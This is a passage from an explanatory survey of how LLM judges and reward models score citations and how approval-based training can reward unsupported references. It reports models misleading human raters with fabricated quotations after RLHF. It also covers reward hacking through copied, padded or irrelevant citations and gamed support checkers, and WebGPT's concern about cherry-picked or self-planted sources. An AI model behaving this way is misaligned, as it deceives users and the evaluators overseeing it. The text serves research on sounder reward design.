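(An asterisk marks an effect that is not statistically significant.)

All four judges favoured diverse sources by more than the researchers did (1.8 points). The effect of additional content was also larger for every judge, perhaps because human votes contain more random variation, so the judges didn't necessarily give diversity more relative weight. Relative to the effect of content, the effect of diversity was larger for Llama and Skywork than for the researchers, and about the same for Gemma and Qwen.

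The judges disagreed about the number of citations. If the two citation effects simply add up, an answer one standard deviation ahead on both diversity and number gains about 5 to 7 points with Llama, Gemma or Qwen. With Skywork it changes by

$$7.0 - 12.8 = -5.8 \text{ points}$$

A developer who switched from one of the general judges to Skywork could therefore go from rewarding heavily cited answers to penalising them, without changing the prompt. The penalty doesn't show that Skywork detects bad citations, because citing a good source repeatedly also lowers the score. A smaller model from the same Skywork series scored answers with links higher in 75% of the comparisons above, so a preference for links can coexist with a penalty for many citations.

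On the much smaller set of ResearchQA comparisons, only Llama and Gemma significantly favoured diversity, and citation count had no significant effect on any judge. The judges also didn't significantly penalise mismatched citations (for Llama, the estimated effect was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to +4.0). Lack of access to the sources can't explain this, because the mismatches were visible in the answers.

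Changing the prompt made little difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step left 84% to 95% of their SciArena decisions unchanged. Telling them to ignore length left 97% to 99% unchanged, even though three of the four judges clearly favoured longer answers.

### Damaged reference lists

These correlations can't show whether judges respond to a citation's validity, so Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment. In each of the 169 ResearchQA pairs, they chose one answer at random and altered its reference list. The answer's text and its citation numbers stayed the same. They tried four alterations:

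1. They replaced every publication year with a year in the future.
2. They replaced every year with a random incorrect year in the past.
3. They shuffled the words in each title.
4. They swapped the web addresses among the references, so that titles no longer matched their links.

The first three lowered preference for the altered answer by between 5.9 and 20.1 percentage points, and the drop was highly significant for every judge. Swapping the addresses lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant only for Gemma and Skywork. (The swap requires at least two references, so it covered 126 pairs.)

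For a reader who wants to check the answer, this order is almost backwards. If the year is wrong or the title is scrambled, the link still leads to the right paper. Judges penalised the swap least, but it is the most disruptive fault for a reader who clicks, because the links then lead to the wrong papers and the reader has to search for the titles instead.

A judge can detect that a scrambled title makes no sense, but it can detect a swapped address only by opening the page or recognising the paper from the address, which may contain only a string of numbers. The results therefore suggest that judges respond mostly to whether a reference looks right.

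The effect of wrong years is harder to explain. Answers lost 2.7 to 9.2 more points for incorrect past years than for future years, even though a paper from the future is obviously impossible. If the judges had learned the true dates in training, they should have detected both errors. They may instead have scored answers lower for seeming to rely on old research. That explanation is uncertain, because none of the judges significantly favored newer sources on SciArena.

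These effects were large enough to change decisions. When a judge had preferred an answer regardless of the order in which the two were shown, shuffling the titles made the judge choose the other answer in at least one order 36% to 46% of the time. Replacing the years with incorrect past ones did so 37% to 67% of the time. Hou and colleagues conclude that judges are sensitive to these changes, but leave open how much judges rely on whether references are valid. The experiment did not vary whether a paper supported the claim attached to it.

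### Giving judges a way to check

An obvious remedy is to let judges look things up. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that could search the web and run code. A language model first decides which tools suit the answers. The fact-checking tool splits each answer into separate claims, rewrites them to make sense alone, and searches the web for evidence. A model then chooses between the answers using the tools' findings. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge.

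To test fact-checking, the researchers generated pairs of long factual answers and put errors into one answer in each pair. GPT-4o with a simple prompt chose the correct answer 63% of the time, and adding the tools raised this to 81%. But with a longer prompt that had it write its own answer first, GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time without tools, and the tools added only 2 points. Human raters without specialist training chose correctly 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie.

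Tools helped most with hard programming problems. Without them, judges chose the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The incorrect programs came from GPT-4, and the judges may have preferred its style. With tools, accuracy rose to about 70%.

The results were less encouraging elsewhere:

- On hard maths problems, the judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the longer prompt without tools did better.
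- On simple programming problems, which judges already handled well, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points.
- In a review of 30 failures, the system had picked the wrong tool in 9. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

The fact-checker searches for evidence that a claim is true but doesn't test whether the page cited for the claim supports it, so an answer with true claims and irrelevant references could pass every check. Hou and colleagues recommend giving judges access to the cited documents, which would at least let them test whether the documents support the claims.

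Extra information can even make a judge worse. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges noticed that an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, with any statement of the replacement removed. In some conditions they also saw an entry from a record of replacements.

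When the record was correct, judges caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would have done. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements, so that the record listed those old standards as still in force. The results for the 24 outdated citations affected were:

| Judge | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
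| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges still had the documents they had used to catch these errors, but they passed most of the answers without comment. They also caught fewer errors when the entry was changed to "no replacement recorded", which was true. When the record was described as incomplete or labelled an unverified note, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the errors it had been missing. Either change also brought back false alarms about older standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

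The sample is small and covers one kind of document, but the drop appeared again when the researchers deleted a different random half of the record. A tool that checks links could cause similar problems. Its report that a page exists is true and useful, but a judge might treat it as a reason not to compare the page with the claim.

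## How approval of citations becomes a training signal

When neither raters nor reward models open the sources, training can turn a slight preference for references into a strong habit of adding them.

### From one vote to a changed model

Suppose a rater sees two answers that make the same claim about the Webb telescope, one with a link to a NASA page and one with no links. The rater votes for the one with the link without opening the page. The recorded vote doesn't show that the rater didn't read the page.

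Now take a toy reward model with a single adjustable number, $w$, which is the bonus it gives an answer for having references. It starts at zero, so the model predicts a 50% chance for each answer. Each vote for the answer with references changes $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \eta(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model had given to the rater's choice and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. With $\eta = 0.01$, this vote raises $w$ from 0 to 0.005. Votes against references push it back down. If raters choose the answer with references 57% of the time, $w$ settles where the prediction matches the votes:

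$$w = \ln\frac{0.57}{0.43} \approx 0.28$$

Developers then train the answering model on these scores, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty and training runs all the way to its optimum, the odds that an answer has references grow by a factor of $e^{w/\beta}$. For a model that originally gave references in 20% of its answers, the result is:

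| Strength of the penalty ($\beta$) | Answers with references after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

Real reward models have billions of parameters, and developers usually stop training before reaching the optimum. But the calculation shows why training can produce a model that nearly always gives references, even when raters prefer them only 57% of the time.

The bonus for references is the same whether or not the cited page supports the claim. A system can earn it by searching more thoroughly, or by attaching a page that shares a few words with the answer, which is easier. Good research may still win votes by improving the answer itself, but the bonus adds nothing to that incentive.

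### When an unsupporting citation pays

The condition given earlier for bad citations to stop paying can be solved for $q$, now the chance that a rater detects the fault. With a gain of $g$ when the fault goes unnoticed and a loss of $L$ when it doesn't, the average effect is $(1 - q)g - qL$, so a bad citation pays as long as

$$q < \frac{g}{g + L}$$

Take a gain of 7 percentage points in the chance of winning and a loss of 20. The threshold is 7/27, or about 26%. At a detection rate of 10%, the citation still gains 4.3 points on average. At 40%, it loses 3.8. (The threshold was only about 9% in the earlier example because it assumed that every rater who found a bad citation would vote against the answer, which made the loss much larger.)

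To detect an unsupported claim, a rater has to open the cited source and notice that it doesn't support the claim. If 30% of raters open the source and 60% of those notice the problem, $q$ is only 18%, so the citation still raises expected approval even though the share of raters who open the source is above the threshold.

Even an average detection rate above 26% may not prevent training from adding bad citations to some answers. Suppose answers about cooking and tax law contain equal numbers of bad citations, and raters detect 60% of those in cooking and 2% of those in tax law. The average detection rate is 31%, so bad citations lose 1.4 points overall, but they lose 9.2 points in cooking and gain about 6.5 in tax law. A reward model can distinguish the two subjects from the text, so training could remove bad citations from the cooking answers and add them to the tax answers.

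It is tempting to take $g$ from published votes, since the coefficient that Miroyan and colleagues found for irrelevant citations is worth about 7 points. That would be a mistake, because their votes come from a mixture of people who checked and people who didn't. If the coefficient were causal, 7 points would be the whole expected effect, with the losses from detection already subtracted. With a detection rate of 10% and a loss of 20 points, the gain from an undetected citation would then be

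$$g = \frac{7 + 0.10 \times 20}{0.90} = 10$$

and the threshold would be 10/30, or 33%. A positive effect in the votes would also mean that bad citations already paid on that platform, whatever the detection rate was. But the coefficient is a correlation, so it doesn't establish this.

### What WebGPT's raters had to do

OpenAI worked on making answers checkable before citations became a standard feature of chatbots. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser. The model could save an extract from a page only if the words appeared there. It then wrote an answer from these extracts, and raters saw both.

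The citations were meant to make rating easier and more accurate. Checking an arbitrary claim can take expertise and hours of research, while checking whether an extract supports it is a smaller, better-defined task. Nakano and colleagues therefore asked raters to judge how trustworthy each source was and mark how well the references supported each claim, without requiring them to research the facts independently. Raters could accept a claim without a reference if it was common knowledge. In the final comparison, they were to give the most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, ahead of whether it answered the question.

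A comparison took about ten minutes on average, and raters earned an hourly wage, so they had less reason to rush than people paid per task. But for most of the project, Nakano and colleagues required the whole procedure in only one comparison out of ten, and raters could skip everything except the final rating in the other nine.

That final rating was also the only part used in training. Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model on about 16,000 comparisons to predict which answer raters preferred, but not which claims they had marked as unsupported. They also tried training it to predict some of the other judgments, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy on preferences. The raters' careful assessment of sources could therefore affect the model only by changing which answer they preferred.

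WebGPT had two safeguards that the toy model above lacks. It couldn't invent quotations, and its reward model scored answers together with their references. But it could still select which evidence to quote. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure encouraged models to "cherry-pick references" that raters would find convincing, even if these didn't fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that thought alone can make a wish come true.

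In its announcement of the system, OpenAI predicted that citations would eventually not be enough to evaluate accuracy, because a capable enough model would choose sources to persuade. OpenAI hoped debate between models would help.

Nakano and colleagues also described a more extreme possibility, in which a model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. If the model did this by chance and raters approved the answer, training would reinforce the behaviour. Raters who checked the link wouldn't find the fault, because the page would exist and support the claim. The researchers considered this risk very low for WebGPT because it could only send searches and follow links.

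### An experiment on approval and correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how human judgments change when a model trains on approval. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described at the beginning. In their main task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and the model had to choose one and argue for it.

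The researchers first trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model, to imitate human arguments. They then trained two versions of it further, one using a reward model based on human judgments of arguments about the same kind of passage, and the other using a reward model based on general votes from Chatbot Arena.

Thirty-five experienced readers then judged answers from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. They could see the passage, which would take about 15 minutes to read in full, but had only three minutes. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

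| | Trained on task judgments | Trained on Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Change in overall approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Readers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that readers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The model's accuracy barely changed. With the first reward model, readers ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

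The first two rows also show where the extra approval went. Suppose half of the answers were right both before and after training. Let $T$ be the change in approval of right answers and $F$ the change for wrong ones. Overall approval then changes by $(T + F)/2$ and the error rate by $(F - T)/2$. For the version trained on Chatbot Arena votes, this gives

$$T = 9.4 - 7.4 = 2.0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad F = 9.4 + 7.4 = 16.8$$

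So nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. For the other version, approval of right answers fell by about 10 points while approval of wrong ones rose by about 22. (These increases for wrong answers are smaller than those in the table, which covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

Displayed evidence helped persuade readers. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with general reasoning. After training, it added what looked like quotations from the passage, with figures in billions of dollars for the economic benefits of open access. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. A reader commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

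In another case, the model was given a story about robots called the Belphins and claimed that they were an alien race. Before training, it quoted a character saying that everybody was happy, and a reader noticed that the quote was irrelevant. After training, it selected a passage with the words "beyond the stars", and a reader accepted the answer because the passage seemed to provide the necessary evidence.

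These examples show invented and selected evidence becoming more convincing, but not whether it became more common. The model already invented evidence before training, and Wen and colleagues don't report how often it did so before or after. They also didn't test links or references to outside sources.

In a second task, writing computer programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Human judges wrote and ran their own tests, but they still approved 47.9% of wrong programs after training, up from 29.6% before. Checking that a cited page exists and is on topic could fail in a similar way, because a citation can pass that check without supporting the claim.

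### Objections to the experiment

Wen and colleagues describe their method as a standard training process. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result.

The critics' main objections concern the information given to the models. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not detect invented quotations. The answering model received only about the first 480 tokens of the passage. When the critics had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, it judged that nearly nine in ten no longer contained enough information to settle the question. Training under these conditions can still make a model more persuasive, but can do little to make it more accurate.

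The critics then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave both models the full passage, and had the answering model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose to about 70%, while it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

They also tried the newer model and prompts with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed low, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on more than the missing text and may not carry over to other models or prompts.

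The original researchers replied that they had left out the passage on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They also said that shortening inputs is common, and that they never instructed or directly rewarded the model to deceive anyone. They now call the work a "model organism", an example built deliberately to study a problem.

The reply is reasonable about the reward model, because evaluators often don't see the source. Many raters don't open links, and most reward models can't. The reply is less convincing about the answering model, because a search system normally has the text of the pages it cites. The experiment is closer to a case where the search has found no useful page and the system must still produce a convincing answer.

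The critics' evidence also has limits. They reran only one of the three training setups and didn't repeat the human study. Their model was more accurate, but about 30% of its answers were still wrong, and nobody measured whether those wrong answers had become more persuasive. They found a less serious fault in the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun that experiment.

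One comparison in the original paper suggests that the flawed reward mattered. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct answers, its accuracy improved, and its wrong answers misled readers far less than those of the models trained on approval. If that run used the same shortened passages, the missing text alone doesn't explain why accuracy failed to improve under the other rewards.

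### From the experiment to deployed systems

Approval can rise without any gain in correctness, at least when neither the reward model nor the answering model has the evidence. This does not establish that training on approval made deployed systems cite badly, and no published experiment seems to have tested that claim directly.

Naboulsi's 2026 study, described earlier, comes closest to testing this. It found that post-trained models fabricated far more references than models without that training, as we would expect if training rewarded references because people approve of them. But post-training also teaches models to follow instructions and write in the format of an assistant, and either could lead them to invent references. In an older comparison, which points the other way, GPT-4 made fewer errors in its references than GPT-3, but GPT-4 is also a much more capable model.

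In the Search Arena data, Miroyan and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cited fewer sources than otherwise similar models, apparently because they filtered out irrelevant pages. Yet reasoning models generally won more votes. Raters' preference for citations may still affect training, but it hasn't prevented developers from building popular models that cite less.

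Bad citations also have causes that don't involve votes. A search may find no suitable page, or a system may match pages to an answer it has already written. A company may instruct its model to cite something for every claim. Any of these could produce the failures that the audits found, even if citations didn't affect how raters voted.

A direct test would start with one model and one set of paired answers. Researchers would randomly assign raters to see the answers with or without their references. They would train a reward model on each group's votes, then use each reward model to train a copy of the original model with the same search tool. If the copy trained on votes with visible references cited more pages than the other copy, but a smaller share of those pages supported its claims, the raters' preference for references would be the likely cause. A third group, required to read the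 sources before voting, would show how much checking reduces the problem.

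## Rewarding support instead of the presence of citations

A reward can depend on whether a source supports an answer only if the grader reads the source. Hou and colleagues' model judges were given only the answers, as most reward models are. Since 2024, several groups have trained models with rewards that use the cited text. The models' citations usually improved, but a model can also increase this kind of reward without helping the reader, for example by copying sentences from the source or leaving out claims that are hard to support.

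### Separate rewards for correctness and citations

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions from five retrieved passages. They first had it imitate cited answers from ChatGPT, because on its own it rarely cited anything. They then scored its answers on three counts:

1. Correctness: an answer gains 0.2 points for each item it includes from a list of key information, and loses 0.2 for each item it misses.
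2. Citation recall: it gains 0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages support, and loses 0.2 for each sentence they don't.
3. Citation precision: it gains 0.2 for each citation that helps support its sentence, and loses 0.2 for each that doesn't.

The reward is the sum. A natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text implies another, checked the citations, so the method needed no human raters. But it needed the lists of key information, which existing collections of questions provide.

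The model wrote several versions of each sentence, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring combinations. They then continued with reinforcement learning. The scores before and after these two stages were:

| Type of question | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 35.6 → 40.1 | 74.8 → 77.8 | 68.0 → 76.3 |
| Requests for an explanation | 12.0 → 11.5 | 49.7 → 60.9 | 45.7 → 60.2 |
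| Questions with a list as the answer | 17.3 → 16.7 | 18.7 → 19.5 | 18.9 → 20.0 |

Citations improved most for explanations, where correctness fell slightly. Huang and colleagues took the rewards from the automatic measures they also used for testing, so part of the gain may come from answers that score higher on those measures without being better supported.

They also trained models with some of the rewards removed. Without the citation rewards, citation recall on ambiguous questions fell from 77.7 to 49.5. Without the correctness reward, the score for finding correct list entries fell from 17.5 to 12.6, while the citation scores barely changed. On the other two types of question, correctness fell by less than one point.

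Results on ExpertQA, a collection of specialist questions that the model hadn't trained on, show what happened to unsupported claims. The share of sentences with support rose from 51% to 66%, but the 2,169 answers also shrank from 7,293 sentences to 6,256 in total. Multiplying these figures gives:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences | about 3,740 | about 4,140 |
| Unsupported sentences | about 3,550 | about 2,120 |

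The model therefore wrote somewhat more supported sentences and far fewer unsupported ones, but the share of factual claims stayed at about 84%. If the omitted sentences had been mostly false, that share should have risen, so many of them were probably true. The study didn't measure whether readers would have wanted them.

A support reward particularly discourages true claims when the search has gone badly, because a model that knows facts missing from the retrieved passages must either leave them out or state them without support. For the requests for an explanation, the passages contained only about 9% of the key information, while ChatGPT's answers contained 13%.

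The model can also attach an irrelevant passage, which the checker may accept. Huang and colleagues found irrelevant citations when they inspected 30 answers from a trained model. Their percentages correspond to 19 citation errors. In 12 of these the model had misread or wrongly combined passages, in 6 it had cited irrelevant ones, and in 1 it had mixed up the passage numbers. Some of the irrelevant citations came with answers that the model seemed to have written from its own knowledge because no passage was relevant. After training, its answers also stayed closer to the wording of the passages.

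### When a copied sentence wins

Copying a source can score higher than giving a better answer. Suppose a driver asks how to get a 30-tonne lorry across the river near Harrow Bridge, the closed bridge in the earlier example. The system has the news report about the closure and a council page saying that Felden Bridge, four miles upstream, takes lorries of up to 40 tonnes.

One answer copies a single sentence from the report: "In June, divers found that the river had washed away part of a pier." It cites the report, so its citation recall, precision and F1 are all 1, but it doesn't tell the driver what to do.

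A fuller answer has five sentences with one citation each. It says that Harrow Bridge is closed to everything except bicycles, that divers found damage to a pier, that the driver can cross at Felden Bridge, that Felden Bridge can carry 40 tonnes, and that the detour should take about 15 minutes. The 15-minute estimate is sensible, but the council page gives no time. Recall and precision are both 4/5, so F1 is 0.80, which is lower than the copied sentence's score.

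Now add a coverage score for four things the driver needs to know: the closure, the reason for it, the other bridge and that bridge's weight limit. The copied sentence covers one of them and the fuller answer covers all four. If coverage has weight $w$ and F1 has the rest, the two scores are

$$(1 - w) \times 1 + w \times 0.25 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1 - w) \times 0.80 + w \times 1$$

The fuller answer wins once $w$ is above 0.21. With equal weights it scores 0.90 against 0.63.

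Huang and colleagues add up points instead of averaging, which changes the problem. By their rules, the fuller answer would beat the copied sentence even without the correctness reward, because each supported sentence adds to the total:

| Answer | Citation points | Correctness points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copied sentence | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Fuller answer | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Five copied sentences on the bridge's history | 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 |

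If only citations were rewarded, five copied sentences about the bridge's history would win. Averaging the citation scores favours an answer that says little, while adding them up favours one padded with easy material. The correctness reward puts the fuller answer ahead of the five copied sentences, but eight copied sentences would score 2.4 and win again. Limiting length helps, and Huang and colleagues limited the answers they sampled for training to five sentences, or ten for lists.

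### Testing whether the model needed the text

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, trained a model without an outside checker. The model answers questions about a long document and cites individual sentences from it. To score a citation, the researchers compare how probable the model finds its own statement in two conditions:

$$\text{reward} = \log P(\text{statement} \mid \text{cited text alone}) - \log P(\text{statement} \mid \text{document without the cited text})$$

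The reward is high if the model can produce the statement from the cited text but not from the rest of the document. They sampled ten possible citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. Then they trained the model to prefer its answer with the new citations over the same answer with the original ones. Because both versions contained the same statements, this comparison didn't reward copying or leaving out hard claims.

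This stage needed about 2,000 documents with questions and no human labels. The ten samples usually contained only about five different citations, and each required two probability calculations, which takes little compute. However, the developer needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide in full.

GPT-4o judged the results. Average citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9, or to 79.1 when the trained model also chose the best of ten citations while answering. Answer correctness barely changed, from 69.6 to 69.8. Because the judge was separate from the reward, the citation gain is better evidence of improvement than a gain on a test that reuses the training checker.

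The reward measures use, in the sense introduced at the beginning, and use can differ from support. Some invented probabilities show how:

| Statement and cited text | With cited text alone | Without cited text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detail that only the cited text contains | 0.60 | 0.02 | 3.40 |
| Berlin is Germany's capital, cited to a page that says so | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Sydney is Australia's capital, cited to a page that calls it the largest city | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.00 |

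A correct citation for Berlin gets almost no reward because the model can answer correctly without it, while the Sydney citation gets a large one because the cited page caused the mistake. A correct citation can also get little reward when another passage contains the same fact, since removing one passage leaves the other.

Chuang and colleagues anticipated that the model could also learn to cite more text instead of better text, because higher-scoring citations tended to be slightly longer. To prevent this, they added random nearby sentences to the original citations when these were shorter than the higher-scoring ones. On questions that combine several documents, training with this precaution raised F1 from 64.1 to 71.5. Training without it lowered F1 to 60.5, and the average citation across all the tests grew from 84 tokens to 153. With 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, however,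 citations grew to 195 tokens even with the precaution, and F1 was 64.4, close to its level before training.

### Citations as part of a larger reward

Reports from deep research agents rarely have one right answer, so developers often score them with a rubric, a list of criteria for answering a particular question. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) combined rubrics with a separate citation reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on questions from several collections, including Search Arena, but didn't use that platform's votes.

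A model judge (GPT-4.1 mini) reads each claim and the retrieved text cited for it. It gives a recall score $r$ of 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and a precision score $p$ of 1 or 0 for whether the text is relevant. The two scores give each claim an F1 score, $f$, and the citation reward is

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6 \times \bar{f} + 0.4 \times v$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is the average of $f$ over all claims (with $f = 0$ if both scores are 0), and $v$ is the share of cited source numbers that match something the agent retrieved. The second term discourages invented references, but it also pays for irrelevant ones. For an answer with a single claim that needs a source, the reward is:

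| What the answer cites | $\bar{f}$ | $v$ | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An irrelevant page that the agent retrieved | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| A page that supports the claim | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

An answer can earn part of the reward meant for support just by including a citation. A separate format reward adds 0.3 points to any answer with at least one citation.

Another weakness in the formula is that it rewards trivial statements. A claim that needs no citation and has none gets full marks. If an answer has four claims that need sources and two have full support, $\bar{f}$ is 0.50. Adding four remarks that need no source raises $\bar{f}$ to 0.75 and the citation reward from 0.70 to 0.85, although the sourcing hasn't changed.

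Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on four tests from 53.9 to 65.6. On a test about scientific literature that also scores citation recall and precision, its score rose from 72.3 to 88.3. Reinforcement learning used 27,000 hours of processor time, compared with 136 for the preceding stage, in which the model imitated examples from GPT-5.

The citation reward probably contributed little to the overall gain. Shao and colleagues used it only for the first 650 steps of the main run. When they continued one run both with and without it, performance was comparable. They attribute the improvement to the rubrics.

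Their rubrics also changed during training. At each step, another model compared several of the agent's answers and wrote new criteria, including penalties for undesirable behaviour. Shao and colleagues say these penalties can suppress reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the score without doing what the developers wanted. They give the example of copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision. In a small demonstration on one question, some answers contained irrelevant Python code, which became less common after the new criteria penalised it. With a fixed rubric, developers would have to anticipate such behaviour.

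Developers must also decide how much citations count against everything else. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) sets out a similar reward:

$$R = 0.5 R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2 R_{\text{format}} + 0.2 R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1 R_{\text{search}}$$

With these weights, a gain of 0.4 on the rubric would make up for losing the entire citation reward. If the rubric asks for specific facts, an agent may score higher by stating them without support than by leaving them out.

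### Support that counts only for a right answer

When questions have known answers, developers can make the citation reward depend on a correct answer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents on puzzles that require several linked facts. An invented example is to name the film whose director was born in the same town as a certain prizewinning novelist. The agent has to identify the novelist and the town before it can find the director and the film.

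A language model first splits the puzzle into single facts. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then judges the agent's answer:

1. It checks whether the answer names the people, places or works involved in each fact.
2. It reads the text the agent retrieved from its cited pages and decides whether that text fully supports each fact.
3. Software keeps only the supported facts that connect to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

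The share of facts that pass all three steps, divided by the highest share among the agent's attempts at the same puzzle, gives a support score $S$. The total reward is

$$R = 0.7A + 0.3AS$$

where $A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns at least 0.7 and a well-supported one up to 1. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations are.

For the larger of the two agents, the researchers compared training on this reward with training on right answers alone. The first column covers BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, and the other two cover a subset that all three versions solved:

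| Training | Right answers | Pages cited | Facts supported and connected (of 10.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.5% | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Right answers only | 18.9% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Right answers and support | 24.8% | 4.3 | 5.2 |

Rewarding only right answers made support worse, because the agent could take shortcuts such as checking only the last clue. Rewarding support as well improved both support and accuracy. Even then, only about half of the facts in a typical puzzle had connected support.

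Without the connection check, the agent learned a new way to game the reward, by finding people or places that fitted a single fact but had nothing to do with its answer. In the film puzzle, it could name any novelist who had won the prize and cite a page that proved it. The smaller agent's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

Its accuracy fell further, to 13.3%, when wrong answers could also earn points for support, which was below the 14.1% it had before reinforcement learning. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above average. Most attempts are wrong early in training, so a well-cited wrong answer could score highest and be reinforced.

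Zhang and colleagues also counted at most 20 cited addresses, to stop an agent from citing a huge number of pages so that one of them would contain the evidence.

The method needs puzzles with known answers, so it can't be used directly for a question such as whether a city should build a tramway. A model judge rated the agents' reports on open questions higher after this training, but it scored qualities such as insight and readability, which can improve without better citations.

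### Shortcuts that a support score can miss

All of these designs except Chuang and colleagues' would reward an answer written from memory as long as the system later found a supporting page. This encourages the system to search for pages that agree with its claim, which is unlikely to turn up evidence that the claim is wrong.

A related shortcut is to choose a weak page because it agrees with the claim. In these designs, citing a careless blog can earn as many points as citing a national statistics office if both contain the claim. Selvam and Ghosh showed that features other than support can affect which page gets cited. They found 113 pairs of pages that supported the same required fact and had GPT-5.4 answer from frozen search results. When they rewrote one page with headings and lists instead of plain paragraphs, it received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84),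 with no increase in total citations. They varied layout and wording, not reliability, so this doesn't show that models prefer weak pages. But a reward based only on support would give a model no incentive to correct such a preference.

A checker's errors become more serious when a model trains on its decisions, because training reinforces whatever the checker wrongly accepts. Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 156 of 164 decisions about support (95.1%). The answers it judged came from the agent before reinforcement learning, so it could be less accurate on answers from an agent trained to satisfy it.

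Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward didn't always do best on outside tests. They suggest that models may have learned to produce what the training judge scores highly, though differences between the training and test questions could also explain the result. Having people check a sample of citations repeatedly during training is a sensible precaution, since a single check at the start would miss any later decline in the judge's accuracy.

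### Checking a random sample

Automatic checkers can check every answer, but people would take too long. Liu and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes per answer. At that pace, checking one answer to each of the 31,000 questions in the final stage of InstructGPT's training would take about 2,100 hours, while checking 7% of those answers would take about 145 hours.

A small sample can be enough if failures cost a lot. Let $s$ be the chance that someone checks a citation and $d$ the chance that the check catches a bad one, so the chance of detection is $sd$. With the earlier break-even condition, where $g$ is the gain from an undetected bad citation and $L$ the loss from a detected one, bad citations stop paying when

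$$s > \frac{g}{d(g + L)}$$

For a gain of 7 points, the necessary sample rates are:

| Penalty ($L$) | Perfect checker | Checker that catches 91% | Checker that catches 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 28% | 70% |
| 100 | 6.5% | 7.2% | 18% |
| 500 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 3.7% |

(The 91% and 37% are the shares of unsupported statements that two checkers caught in the audits described earlier.)

In a preference vote, the largest penalty an answer can receive for a bad citation is losing the vote. Subtracting points from a reward instead lets a developer make the penalty as large as necessary.

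Heavy penalties also punish false alarms. If the checker wrongly rejects a good citation with probability $a$, good citations stop paying once

$$s > \frac{g}{a(g + L)}$$

HallOumi, the checker that caught 91% of unsupported statements, also rejected 24% of supported ones. With a penalty of 100, the sample rate would have to be above 7.2% to deter bad citations and below 27% to avoid deterring good ones. Above 27%, the model would do better by citing nothing, or by copying sentences that the checker is unlikely to reject. Having a person review each failure before the penalty applies would reduce false alarms, and would be practical if failures in the sample were rare.

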